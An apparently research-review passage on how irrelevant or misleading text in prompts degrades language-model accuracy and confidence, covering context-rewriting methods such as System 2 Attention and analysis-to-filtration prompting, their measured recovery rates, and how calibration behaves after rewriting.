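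The figures shouldn't be guesses. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) describes one way to base them on the model's own probabilities, though its experiments didn't involve distractors. For each example question, the experimenters recorded the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and added "I'm sure" if it was above 0.5. In a reversed version, they added an expression of doubt if the probability was below a threshold. They chose 48 examples with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so that the prompt covered easy and hard questions.

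If ten worked examples all state 65% confidence and all turn out to be right, together they show an underconfident solver. A calibrated set would include some failures. *UNCLE* (2025), a study of how models express uncertainty, has a prompt format that pairs a good answer with a bad one. *REHEARSE* (2025) goes further by having the model answer a series of questions, scoring its stated confidence with a proper scoring rule, and putting a short summary of the results at the start of later prompts, so the model has a record of its own mistakes.

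No published test seems to combine distractors, worked examples of justified doubt and a measure of calibration. The closest is probably *Enhancing Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with In-Context Learning* (2024), in which models had to reply "unanswerable" when the retrieved passages lacked the answer, or "conflict" when the passages contradicted each other. Both replies express justified doubt, but the study measured their accuracy, not how well the models' confidence matched that accuracy.

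Results from tests without distractors suggest that a few examples won't improve stated confidence much. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) added three examples to its request for stated confidence and compared Brier scores. On GSM8K, all three models improved slightly, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b going from 0.0247 to 0.0237. On TriviaQA, all three got worse, with Qwen3-8B going from 0.246 to 0.272.

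A test of worked examples that express doubt would need more than the four conditions for testing any remedy. It would also have to compare ordinary examples, examples that skip a distractor without comment, and examples that skip one and express doubt, with the same number of examples and a similar length in each prompt. Otherwise, a change in confidence might come from having more examples or a longer prompt.

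## How does rewriting the context work, and how much accuracy does it recover?

In 2023, rewriting the context recovered about 91% of the accuracy that Llama-2-70B-chat had lost because of users' opinions. In later tests with other models and distractors, it recovered between 5% and 85%. In the newest of these tests, from October 2026, rewriting worked when the model deleted the distractor and did almost nothing when the distractor remained, which may explain why the results vary so much.

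### The two calls

S2A takes the whole prompt x, including the question, and calls the same model twice. In the first call, the model rewrites x as x′ and leaves out whatever it considers irrelevant or misleading. In the second call, it answers from x′ alone, without seeing x. Weston and Sukhbaatar write this as

$$x' \sim \mathrm{LLM}\bigl(P(x)\bigr), \qquad y \sim \mathrm{LLM}(x')$$

Here P wraps the user's text in a rewriting instruction, y is the answer, and ~ means the model samples its output. The name comes from psychology, where System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking.

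Rewriting probably works better when it is done in a separate call from answering. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026), models rewrote exam questions to make them clearer, and the benefit disappeared when a model rewrote and answered in a single pass. The paper attributes this to the burden of doing both tasks at once. A simpler explanation is that the original wording stays in the model's context during a single pass. However, the experiment tested unclear questions, not distractors.

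### Why delete text that a model could ignore?

Weston and Sukhbaatar's reason for deleting text is the way attention works. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, represents each token using a weighted average over the tokens in its context. If $s_{ij}$ scores how relevant token j is to token i, the weight on token j is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}$$

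The exponential is never zero, so every irrelevant token keeps some weight, and many small weights add up. If one relevant token has a score of 3 and twenty irrelevant ones have a score of 0, the relevant token gets only about half of the weight. Deleted text gets no weight, which is why Weston and Sukhbaatar describe S2A as a kind of hard attention.

The formula alone doesn't prove much, since a trained network has many layers and can make the weights on irrelevant text very small. Newer experiments support the argument better. *Lost in the Noise* compared arithmetic problems that models got right and wrong, and found far more strong attention to distractor tokens in the wrong ones. That is only a correlation, but *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested the cause directly by adding a distracting sentence to medical exam questions and then blocking all attention to it inside four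 models. Blocking attention raised average accuracy from 40.8% to 64.4%, close to its level on the questions without the added sentence.

Blocking a sentence this way requires access to the model's internals and knowledge of which sentence to block. S2A requires neither, because it prompts the model to select what to leave out as it rewrites the context.

### The prompts and the candy problem

Weston and Sukhbaatar wrote one rewriting prompt for opinions and another for irrelevant facts. The opinion prompt asks the model to extract the part of the user's text that is unbiased and not the user's opinion. The model returns the context under one label and the question under another. The prompt for the second call adds the line "Answer in an unbiased way."

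The relevance prompt, used for maths problems, has the same structure but asks for the part that is "related and useful". Explicitly asking the model to include the question helped, because some models otherwise copied the context and left the question out.

In the candy problem, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, and Mary has three times as many and then adds 10 more. The problem asks how many pieces Mary has, but it also includes the irrelevant detail that Max has 1000 more books than Mary. Without S2A, Llama-2-70B-chat answered 328. With S2A, the first call returned the problem without the sentence about Max, followed by the question of how many pieces of candy Mary has in total. The prompt for the second call therefore no longer contained the number 1000, so the model could not misuse it. The model worked out that Mary had 3 × 5 = 15 pieces, added 10 and answered 25.

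### Results on Llama-2-70B-chat

For the main experiment, Weston and Sukhbaatar used 200 TriviaQA prompts in which the user suggests the right answer, suggests a wrong one or doubts the right one, and always adds "but I'm really not sure". In one prompt, the user asked for the name of the theory that people rise to their own level of incompetence, and doubted that it was the Peter Principle. Llama agreed and named the Dilbert Principle. After S2A removed the user's comment, Llama answered correctly.

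GPT-4 graded the answers against the answer key, and only a top score counted as correct. The last column of the table is the gain divided by the 19.2-point drop in accuracy that the comments caused.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Question with the user's comment | 62.8% | |
| The same, with the debiasing instruction | 71.7% | 46% |
| Rewrite with the original text kept beside it | 74.5% | 61% |
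| S2A | 80.3% | 91% |
| Clean prompt | 82.0% | |

With 200 prompts, the 1.7-point difference between S2A and the clean prompt is well within the margin of error. The debiasing instruction is the same request for an unbiased answer that S2A adds to its second call, so this comparison doesn't test the "feel free to ignore" sentence. The instruction helped mostly when the user had doubted the right answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy was 38% with the instruction, compared with 82% on the clean prompt, while S2A lost only a little accuracy.

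Most of the benefit came from the rewriting. S2A did only slightly worse when the second call did not ask for an unbiased answer, or when the first call returned a single text without separate labels. Asking the model to think step by step, without rewriting the context, did not help.

S2A also helped on the maths problems in GSM-IC, but by less. With distractors on the same topic as the problem, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 61.3%, and with randomly chosen distractors it rose by about 12 points. Adding an instruction to ignore distractors to the problems, without rewriting them, did not consistently improve accuracy. All of these results are averages over three runs.

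In a third experiment, the model commented on arguments that the user claimed to like, dislike or have written. GPT-4 rated the objectivity of the comments at 2.23 out of 5 when the prompt included the user's remark, 3.0 with the clean prompt and 3.82 with S2A, while their quality hardly changed. The score measures how neutral a comment is, not how accurate it is.

### Keeping the original text

Deletion is risky because the model may remove something it needs. Weston and Sukhbaatar therefore tried keeping the original prompt alongside the rewrite. They labelled the original as possibly biased and told the model to answer from the unbiased context. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 74.5%, a loss of a third of S2A's gain. They conclude that a model will still attend to misleading text in its prompt, even when a clean version is there too. The 5.8-point drop could partly be chance in a test this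 small, but it fits the other evidence on attention.

Wu and colleagues found the opposite in their study of I3C, the method that has a model check each suspicious sentence of a maths problem and then adds the results to the prompt. They also tried using those results to delete the irrelevant sentences. The figures are for GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning step by step without worked examples, on two samples of 1,000 GSM-IC problems.

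| Prompt | Two-step problems | Longer problems |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 87.0% | 82.0% |
| Plain ignore instruction | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Irrelevant sentences deleted | 89.2% | 84.8% |
| Irrelevant sentences pointed out (I3C) | 92.7% | 88.6% |

Deleting the sentences did no better than the plain instruction, and pointing them out did clearly better than both. Wu and colleagues explain that the model sometimes flagged a sentence that the solution needed. The model can still use that sentence if it stays in the prompt, but deleting it may make the problem unsolvable.

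The two studies can both be right because they removed different things. A trivia question is complete without the user's guess, so deleting the guess risks little, but a maths problem usually needs nearly every number in it. Part of I3C's lead may also come from the reasoning it adds.

### Analysing before deleting

Wu and colleagues' result suggests that a single rewriting prompt is not a careful enough way to decide what to delete. In *Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) split the work into two steps before the model solves the problem, a method they call analysis-to-filtration prompting (ATF).

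In the analysis step, the model breaks the problem into clauses, judges whether each is relevant, explains why, and identifies the irrelevant information. It follows worked examples containing analyses it wrote itself. In the filtration step, a second prompt asks it to rewrite the problem without the irrelevant information. The rewriting needs a language model because the analysis tends to paraphrase the irrelevant clause, so a program couldn't find the exact words to delete. The model then solves the filtered problem with whatever prompting method the user prefers.

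Jiang and colleagues found GSM-IC's distractors too easy for GPT-3.5, so they wrote harder ones for 500 GSM8K problems. In one problem, Enrique sold 6 shirts. They added a sentence in which he insists that selling an average of 7 shirts a day is the best way to maximise profit.

| Model and method | Clean | Distracted | Ignore instruction | ATF | Share recovered by ATF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
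| GPT-3.5 Turbo, chain-of-thought | 79.3% | 50.2% | 48.4% | 74.9% | 85% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, zero-shot | 75.6% | 52.0% | 58.9% | 71.0% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, least-to-most | 73.4% | 56.8% | 55.2% | 69.9% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 16k, chain-of-thought | 77.8% | 55.2% | 43.6% | 64.8% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 16k, zero-shot | 77.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% | 70.2% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 16k, least-to-most | 75.9% | 56.7% | 52.4% | 72.4% | 82% |

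ATF recovered most of the lost accuracy in five of the six rows, while the ignore instruction lowered accuracy in five. Jiang and colleagues suspect that when distractors are on-topic, a model told to ignore information without first analyzing it also ignores facts it needs. The ordinary chain-of-thought prompt included ten worked examples, six of them from GSM-IC, but the model still lost 22.6 to 29.1 points.

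Jiang and colleagues argue that models can recognise irrelevant information but can't keep it out of their reasoning. When they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo directly, it named the irrelevant sentence in up to 74.9% of all problems. Among the problems that it solved with chain-of-thought prompting only when the distractor was absent, it still named the sentence 70.3% of the time.

The model answered that question in a separate call, so it may not have checked for irrelevant information while solving the problem. But one of Hong and colleagues' medical examples shows the failure within a single response. The researchers had added a sentence about the patient's aunt owning a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. Llama-3.1-8B called the parrot a red herring in its reasoning, then used it as a clue and chose "teardrop cells" over the correct "smudge cells". If models do this often, deleting irrelevant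 text has an advantage over telling the model to ignore it.

ATF's analysis step found the irrelevant information in 78.9% of problems, found none in 18.9% and flagged something else in 2.2%. The misses were less harmful than they look, because the model solved roughly half of those problems anyway. The 2.2% was measured only on problems that contained a distractor, and Jiang and colleagues don't report ATF's accuracy on the original problems, where any deletion would be a mistake.

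### S2A on newer models

Hong and colleagues ran the most thorough later test of S2A. They added one distracting sentence to each of 1,273 questions from MedQA, a set of four-option American medical licensing questions. In one version, the sentence attributed a medical detail to someone other than the patient. In the other, it used a medical term in a joke or metaphor. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote several candidates per question, and the researchers kept the one that pulled that model most strongly towards a wrong option, which makes the test harder than one using everyday irrelevant text.

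The researchers also checked whether each rewrite still contained the distractor, which they defined as at least 80% of its content words.

| Model and type of distractor | Rewrites that kept it | Clean | Distracted | S2A | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, joke or metaphor | 8.4% | 70.9% | 51.7% | 67.5% | 82% |
| Phi-4, other person | 12.4% | 70.9% | 49.6% | 66.1% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, joke or metaphor | 16.1% | 61.7% | 39.2% | 58.3% | 85% |
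| Llama-3.1-8B, other person | 37.4% | 61.7% | 42.1% | 53.1% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B, joke or metaphor | 85.9% | 63.4% | 36.4% | 39.7% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, other person | 90.8% | 63.4% | 31.0% | 33.2% | 7% |
| OLMo-2-7B, joke or metaphor | 98.9% | 42.4% | 23.3% | 24.3% | 5% |
| OLMo-2-7B, other person | 99.6% | 42.4% | 16.4% | 17.7% | 5% |

S2A recovered most of the lost accuracy for Phi-4 and almost none for OLMo-2-7B. Nearly all of this difference is explained by how often the rewrites kept the distractor. When the distractor remained, S2A raised accuracy by at most 0.9 points.

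A newer or more accurate model is not necessarily a better rewriter. Qwen3-8B came out after Llama-3.1-8B and did slightly better on the clean questions, but it copied the distractor into nearly nine out of ten rewrites. Qwen was able to answer more of the questions than it did with S2A. Its accuracy, averaged over both types of distractor, was 36.5% with S2A but 56.4% when Hong and colleagues' own method found a suspicious sentence and blocked attention to it inside the model. Qwen ran with its reasoning mode off, and it might delete the distractor more often if it reasoned about each sentence first, as in ATF.

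Developers can easily test the rewrite by adding known distractors to a few hundred prompts and counting how many remain afterward, without grading any answers. If most of them remain, S2A is unlikely to help.

The plain ignore instruction had even less effect on these questions, changing accuracy by half a point or less for Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3-Meerkat-8B, a medical model. I3C's gains on maths also did not carry over. Combined with chain-of-thought prompting, it lowered accuracy on the distracted questions by 4.7 points for Qwen, 0.7 for Llama and 5.5 for Meerkat. Meerkat followed the format for checking sentences only 37% of the time, so its result is not a fair test of the method, but Llama followed it 99% of the time and still did not improve.

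Hong and colleagues also used two existing medical test sets: MedDistractQA, which has similar but easier distractors, and BiasMedQA, which adds cues meant to trigger common errors of judgement. S2A raised the same three models' accuracy on these sets by 4.0 to 7.1 points. The study did not measure how confident the models were in the answers they gave after rewriting.

### Filtering by influence

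A filter can select context without asking the model what is relevant. In *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, a master's thesis from the University of Trieste, Candussio (2026) measures which sentences of the retrieved passages influenced the model's output and keeps those. Candussio cites S2A as a reason to select context carefully, and compares original, summarised and filtered contexts.

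The context goes into a pipeline that calls the model three times, first to propose an answer, then to comment on whether the answer is correct, and finally to decide. On questions that combine several passages, the pipeline beat direct answers and chain-of-thought prompting. This is only weak evidence for filtering, because the self-criticism may explain the gain and the model received passages already known to be relevant.

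Selecting sentences by influence could also backfire with distractors. In Hong and colleagues' test, when the added sentence turned a right answer into a wrong one, it was the most influential sentence in about 90% of cases for Qwen and Llama. A filter that keeps the most influential sentences would keep most of these distractors. Hong and colleagues instead block the most influential sentence, but only if the model's internal representations indicate that it doesn't fit the rest of the case.

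### What rewriting costs

The most obvious drawback of S2A is the extra time it takes. Rewriting and answering took 3.2 to 4.2 seconds per question in Hong and colleagues' test, compared with about 0.04 seconds for reading off an answer letter directly. The gap would be smaller in practice, since most applications have the model write out its reasoning anyway, which took 2.0 seconds for Llama and 3.4 for Qwen. Rewriting takes longer when there is more text to copy. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest having the model list only the parts to remove, but they did not test this.

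S2A had little effect on clean medical prompts, changing accuracy on the original MedQA questions by between −0.6 and +0.9 points across four models. Rewriting with a weaker model may do more harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, had a model correct each question before Mistral-7B answered it. On error-free questions, accuracy fell from 50.4% to 46.6% when Mistral did the correcting and to 45.1% when Llama-2-7B did. With ChatGPT-3.5, it stayed at about 50%.

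Wang and colleagues used the method on spelling, grammar, speech-recognition and scanning errors, so the size of the loss may not carry over to distractors, though the kinds of mistake probably do. One of their questions began with a statement that natural selection needs long time spans, followed by a request for where Darwin got the idea of an ancient Earth. Llama-2-7B copied the statement and dropped the question. In other cases it added invented content that made the question unanswerable. Weston and Sukhbaatar noticed that weaker models could also cut long texts, such as poems, short.

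S2A also removes suggestions that would have helped. When the user suggested the right answer, accuracy with the debiasing instruction was 92%, ten points above the clean prompt, and this advantage was lost with S2A. Whether this matters depends on how often users are right. If a user suggests the right answer with probability p and a wrong one otherwise, accuracy with the instruction is 0.92p + 0.38(1 − p). Assuming S2A stays at 82% in both cases, the instruction is better only if users are right more than about 81% of the time. People who add that they are really not sure probably aren't right that often, but an expert asking about their own field might be.

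A rewrite can change what the user asked for. One user said they had written an argument mocking exaggerated claims for renewable energy, and asked for a brief comment on it. The model's rewrite removed the sentence about who wrote the argument, but it also replaced the request for a comment with questions about the limitations of renewable energy and whether relying on it alone is realistic. The second call doesn't include the original prompt, so the model answers those questions and cannot detect the change.

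## Can confidence be trusted when the answer comes from a rewritten context?

No published study appears to report ECE, AUROC or selective answering (answering only when confidence is high enough) after a model has rewritten a prompt to remove a distractor. Weston and Sukhbaatar measured S2A's accuracy, quality and objectivity but not its confidence. Studies of retrieval offer indirect evidence because they measure confidence with good passages, bad passages and no passages. These are roughly the contexts that successful and failed rewrites produce.

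*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of rewriting, though it used helpful clues instead of distractors. Four open models guessed a secret object or city, either from clues that arrived one at a time in a dialogue or from a one-turn summary. Accuracy was similar in both formats, but the confidence measures behaved very differently. A rewrite may therefore change confidence even when it preserves accuracy.

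### What a perfect filter would restore

The argument for restoration is simple. If the rewritten context x′ is identical to the clean prompt, the answer y and confidence c from the second call have the same distribution as they would on the clean prompt:

$$x' = x_{\text{clean}} \;\Rightarrow\; p(y, c \mid x') = p(y, c \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

If the rewrite recovers the clean context, every measure of confidence returns to its clean value, including confidence on the errors that remain. Neither an ignore instruction nor a demonstration can guarantee this, because both leave the distractor in the prompt.

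Removing the distractor can at best return a model's ECE and AUROC to their values with clean context. For Llama-3.1-8B in the noise experiment by Liu and colleagues, that would mean matching the results for the gold passage alone, an ECE of 0.093 and an AUROC of 0.684 for separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A rewrite that also made the question clearer could in principle do better.

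If a filter removes everything except the question, the model answers from memory, with the confidence it would have if asked the question alone. This is the right result for a trivia question with a user's guess attached, since the clean prompt is just the question. The ceiling can then be high, as it was for the two commercial models that Meyer and colleagues tested on TriviaQA. But if the question is about a document, the filter has also removed the evidence needed to answer it.

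Real rewrites also seldom match the clean prompt word for word. In the Dogstar example, S2A correctly removed the guess about Johnny Depp, but it also shortened the question to who performs with the band, so the words "American actor" appeared only in the context above it. The answer was still right. It is unknown whether such small changes affect confidence, but the result from Zhang and colleagues is a reason to check.

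### Errors from the first call

Rewriting the context may not restore calibration, because the second call can't compare the rewritten context x′ with the original. At best, its confidence reflects how likely the answer is to be right if the rewrite is sound, but the user needs a probability that also accounts for the chance that the rewrite is faulty.

Suppose 85% of rewrites are sound and lead to 90% accuracy, while 15% are faulty and lead to 30%. Overall accuracy is

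$$0.85 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.30 = 0.81$$

If the model states 90% confidence every time, it is overconfident by 9 points, because 190 of its 1,000 answers are wrong. Of those errors, 105 come from the 150 faulty rewrites. More than half of the errors are therefore in 15% of the answers, but readers cannot identify those answers from the stated confidence.

| Confidence stated | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
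|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.162 |
| 81% for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.154 |
| 90% after a sound rewrite, 30% after a faulty one | 0 | 0.75 | 0.108 |

A developer who knows the failure rate can get the second row by lowering every figure by 9 points, but the third row requires a way to tell which rewrites are faulty.

The 15% is invented but not extreme. In Hong and colleagues' medical test, the share of rewrites that kept the distractor ranged from 8% for Phi-4 on one type of distractor to nearly 100% for OLMo-2-7B. The assumption that the model always states 90% is more doubtful, because some faulty rewrites are easy to spot. For example, a maths problem that has lost one of its numbers can't be solved, and the model might point this out in the second call.

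However, models often fail to react to such gaps. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them. When it didn't, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they declined to answer, especially on questions that needed several facts. Adding retrieved text also made them decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Part of that change is justified, because retrieval also raised accuracy. But a rewritten context that looks complete could well make models less likely to decline even when a fact is missing.

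### A needed fact is deleted

A sentence can look irrelevant and still be necessary. In an example from Joren and colleagues, the question is what country Ali lives in, and the context says that he lives in Paris, which could be in France or Texas. A further sentence about his weekend train trip from Paris to Marseille shows that it is in France. A rewriting model could easily delete that sentence as irrelevant to where he lives. The answer would probably still be France, but if Ali had driven to Dallas instead, the same deletion would probably produce a confident error.

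*An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) examined hallucinations that occur when prompts are compressed. It sorted them by cause, either lost information or altered meaning, and found that lost information was a primary trigger. Compression aims to save tokens, so it probably deletes more useful text than S2A does.

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the confidence of models of about 7 billion parameters on simple factual questions, using a Llama model for English and a Qwen model for Chinese. The unhelpful passages were hard ones that a search system had ranked as similar to the question. The table gives Brier scores for two sources of confidence: agreement among 16 sampled answers, and the confidence the model stated with a single answer. The scores exclude questions the model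 refused to answer.

| Passages in the prompt | English: agreement | English: stated | Chinese: agreement | Chinese: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.445 | 0.250 | 0.477 |
| Ten unhelpful | 0.192 | 0.139 | 0.261 | 0.441 |
| One good, nine unhelpful | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.078 | 0.119 |
| One good, nineteen unhelpful | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.075 | 0.124 |

When confidence is measured by agreement, the Brier score depends far more on whether the good passage is present than on how many unhelpful ones surround it. Going from nineteen unhelpful passages to nine changed the score by no more than 0.003, while replacing the good passage with another unhelpful one raised it by 0.17 to 0.18. A filter that deletes the good passage can therefore worsen the score much more than deleting ten unhelpful ones improves it. Stated confidence follows the same pattern in Chinese but is erratic in English,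 where it scored worse with nine unhelpful passages beside the good one than with nineteen.

These Brier scores partly reflect accuracy. Qwen's accuracy on the questions it answered was 86% with one good and nine unhelpful passages, 41% with no passages and 17% with ten unhelpful ones. With only unhelpful passages, it also refused 36% of all questions, including over a third of those it could normally answer from memory. Zhou and colleagues call this over-refusal. If a filter finds nothing useful, it should probably delete the whole context, because a model given only unhelpful passages is wrong more often and more likely to refuse than a model given none.

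### A distractor is kept

If the first call keeps the distractor, the second call is roughly back in the distracted condition. It may even do worse, because the remaining distractors are the ones the model classified as relevant, and the same model may well accept them again when it answers the question.

Uncertainty estimates may not reveal the problem either. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) sampled ten answers per question and measured how much they differed in meaning. One of their measures roughly counts the distinct answers. On PopQA, Llama-2-chat 7B scored 4.25 without a document, 2.28 with an irrelevant document and 1.17 with a gold one. Mistral-7B scored 4.18 without a document and 1.08 with either kind, so by this measure its uncertainty was the same with an irrelevant document as with a gold one.

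When Llama gave the same answer with and without the irrelevant document, the score barely moved, from 2.27 to 2.22, so nearly all of the drop in the average must come from questions where the answer changed. For some of those questions, Llama may have just repeated that the document didn't help, which would count as agreement and lower the score. But when ordinary search results turned a right answer into a wrong one, the score also fell, from 2.59 to 1.45, when it should have risen.

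These measures come from sampled answers, so stated confidence might react differently. In the noise experiment, however, irrelevant passages raised stated confidence too.

### A claim becomes a fact

In the Dogstar prompt, S2A removed both the user's guess and the doubt attached to it. A faulty rewrite could remove only the doubt and state that Johnny Depp performs with Dogstar. The second call would then receive the user's hesitant guess as a plain statement.

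S2A's format could make this worse. The opinion prompt asks the first call to return its text under the label "Unbiased text context", and Weston and Sukhbaatar strip only the part of the label in brackets before the second call. A false claim would therefore reach the second call labeled as unbiased. The same could happen with retrieved text if a rewrite kept a claim but omitted that it came from an anonymous forum post.

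No study seems to have measured how often rewrites do this or how confident the resulting answers are. It is probably rarer than keeping a distractor but the hardest of these failures for the second call to detect, because the rewritten text is complete and consistent.

### Comparing the answers from both prompts

One possible repair is to have the model answer from both the original prompt x and the rewritten x′, and to lower the confidence when the answers differ. This is only a proposal for rewritten contexts, but researchers have tested a similar comparison between answers with and without retrieved documents.

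Soudani and colleagues multiplied the model's uncertainty by a factor based on three scores between 0 and 1:

$$U_{\text{new}} = \bigl(1.20 - 0.05\,E - 0.05\,R_1 - 0.90\,R_2\bigr)\,U$$

Here E is how closely the answer without documents matches the answer with them, and R₁ and R₂ are how well the documents support each of those answers. If the two answers match and the documents fully support them, uncertainty falls to a fifth of its original value. If all three scores are zero, it rises by 20%. With Llama-2-chat and a separate fact-checking model to score support, AUROC for one standard uncertainty measure rose from 0.675 to 0.759 on Natural Questions, from 0.734 to 0.798 on TriviaQA and from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA.

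Most of this gain seems to have come from checking support for the final answer. The comparison between answers has a weight of only 0.05, and AUROC fell when the researchers lowered the weight on R₂.

Comparing the answers before and after S2A may also be of little use, because they should differ when the rewrite works. In the experiment with users' opinions, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 80.3%. If the rewrite spoiled 5 correct answers per 100 questions, it must have corrected 22.5. If the two prompts otherwise gave the same answer, the answer from x′ was right in 82% of the disagreements and 80% of the agreements, so a disagreement would barely help predict whether that answer was right. Disagreement would be a better warning of an error if the prompts often led to two different wrong answers.

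Zhou and colleagues compared uncertainty instead of answers. Their rule first checks whether the model is certain without any context, then how much the context changes that certainty, and lets the model refuse only if it seems unable to answer correctly. They put ten unhelpful passages in the prompt and compared this rule with one that refuses whenever uncertainty passes a single threshold. For the model without extra training, the share of correct answers and proper refusals rose from 44% to 52%, and the share of answerable questions it wrongly refused fell from 77% to 28%. The test included no good passages, so it doesn't show how often the rule would make a model disregard useful context.

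### Checking the rewrite itself

A more direct approach is to check whether the rewrite lost information needed to answer the question. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether a context was sufficient to answer a question, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. The judgment doesn't require knowing the answer, so a system could make it while running. If the original prompt is sufficient and the rewrite isn't, the call that rewrote the context has probably deleted something necessary.

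Joren and colleagues tested whether knowing if the context is sufficient helps decide which questions a language model should answer, though nobody seems to have tried this with rewritten contexts. They trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from the language model's self-rated confidence and a smaller rater's label of whether the context was sufficient. On HotpotQA, this raised accuracy among the answered questions by over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of them, and by over 10% for Gemma 27B when it answered only those with the lowest predicted risk of error. On Musique, a harder dataset, the label added nothing for Gemma. Refusing to answer whenever the context was insufficient would do worse, because the larger models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly.

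Sufficiency checks can miss false claims, because the study's definition allows a context to be sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong. "Johnny Depp performs with Dogstar" would therefore pass. The support check has the same weakness if it uses x′, because the false statement fully supports the false answer and the formula would cut the uncertainty sharply. Checking support against the original prompt is safer, provided that the checker can tell a hesitant guess from evidence. For trivia questions without passages, both checks have little evidence to assess.

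### Pooling several rewrites

Another proposal is to rewrite the prompt several times, answer from each version and use the agreement among the answers as the confidence. Weston and Sukhbaatar already sample with some randomness, so repeating the rewriting step should produce different prompts, unlike ordinary repeated sampling, which uses the same prompt every time.

The benefit of pooling several rewrites depends on whether their faults are independent. If each of three rewrites has a separate 15% chance of being faulty, at least two are faulty 6% of the time. But if the same prompts mislead the model on every attempt, all three rewrites fail together, and their agreement makes a wrong answer look reliable. OLMo-2-7B kept nearly all of the medical distractors, so pooling its rewrites would help little. For Llama-3.1-8B, which kept 16% to 37%, one would have to rewrite the same prompts repeatedly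 to find out whether pooling helps.

The closest tested method to sampling several rewrites had little effect on average. Liu and colleagues queried each model three times with the same passages, took the most frequent answer and averaged the confidence the model stated when it gave that answer. Compared with chain-of-thought prompting, average ECE fell by 0.01 to 0.03 in three models and rose by 0.03 in Qwen2.5-7B. AUROC rose by 0.06 for Llama, fell by 0.03 for R1-Qwen and hardly changed for the other two. Varying the rewrites might do better, but generating three rewrites and answering from each would take six calls per question.

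### Asking for confidence with both texts in view

If the second call included both the original context and the rewrite, the model could judge the rewrite, but keeping the original reduced S2A's accuracy gain by about a third. A third call could avoid that loss. The system would generate the answer from x′ alone, then show the model the original, the rewrite and the answer, and ask only for a confidence score.

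This too is untested, and it lets the distractor affect the confidence figure again. Since extra context alone raised confidence on average in *Reasoning Shift*, the third call might detect a deleted fact but overstate confidence when the rewrite was sound.

The way a model is asked about its confidence could matter as much as the text in its context. Zhang and colleagues compared P(True), which asks whether a guess is correct, with a question that asks whether the clues so far are enough to make the guess the only correct answer. In the city game, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.67 with P(True) and 0.35 with the sufficiency question. A gap of 0.35 is still poor, and the sufficiency question suits a game where each clue rules out more cities. The equivalent question for a rewritten context would be whether the rewrite left out or changed anything the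 answer depends on.

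## What repairs confidence when the prompt alone does not?

Among the methods that act directly on confidence, fine-tuning has the best evidence on prompts with distractors. Liu and colleagues trained four small models on about 2,000 of their own answers, and ECE and AUROC improved in all four. The models were still far from well calibrated, though, with no model's average ECE falling below 0.26 in the main test.

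The other methods leave the model unchanged and call it several times. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) adds distractors and lowers the confidence of answers that change. DINCO (ICLR 2026) compares a model's confidence in its answer with its confidence in alternatives. Repeated sampling counts how often the model gives the same answer.

| Method | What it needs | What it was tested on |
|---|---|---|
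| NOVA fine-tuning | Access to the model's weights and about 2,000 training examples | Questions with irrelevant, related and counterfactual passages |
| CaliDist | 200 labelled examples per task, extra calls and usually a fixed list of answers | Mostly classification and multiple-choice questions without distractors |
| DINCO | Extra calls | Ordinary questions without irrelevant text |
| Repeated sampling | Extra calls | GSM-IC for accuracy, noisy passages for confidence |

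### How NOVA makes its training data

Liu and colleagues took 6,000 training questions from HotpotQA and gave each one three passages. Some sets included the gold passage and at least one counterfactual passage, some included the gold passage with related or irrelevant ones, and some had no gold passage. Each model answered every question 16 times, following the rules in the noise-aware prompt.

A series of filters then reduced the 96,000 responses to fewer than 2,000. These are the numbers for Llama-3.1-8B:

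| Filter | Responses left |
|---|---|
| None | 96,000 |
| The answer, confidence and passage judgments are readable | 78,200 |
| The passage judgments are correct | 35,255 |
| The reasoning mentions the rules | 28,790 |
| Only the best response to each question | 4,895 |
| Only questions that survive in all four models | 2,801 |
| Equal numbers from each group of passages | 1,945 |

The third filter searches for words such as "rules" and "Step 4", so it can confirm that a response mentions the rules but not that the response applies them well.

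The fourth filter determines which confidence figures the model learns from. For each question it keeps the response with the lowest Brier score, (confidence − outcome)². Suppose a model gives four responses to one question: right at 90% confidence, right at 60%, wrong at 80% and wrong at 20%. Their scores are 0.01, 0.16, 0.64 and 0.04, so the filter keeps the right answer at 90%. If the model never answers a question correctly, the filter keeps the wrong answer with the lowest confidence. The model therefore learns to state high confidence on questions it can answer and low confidence on those it can't, without labels from a stronger model.

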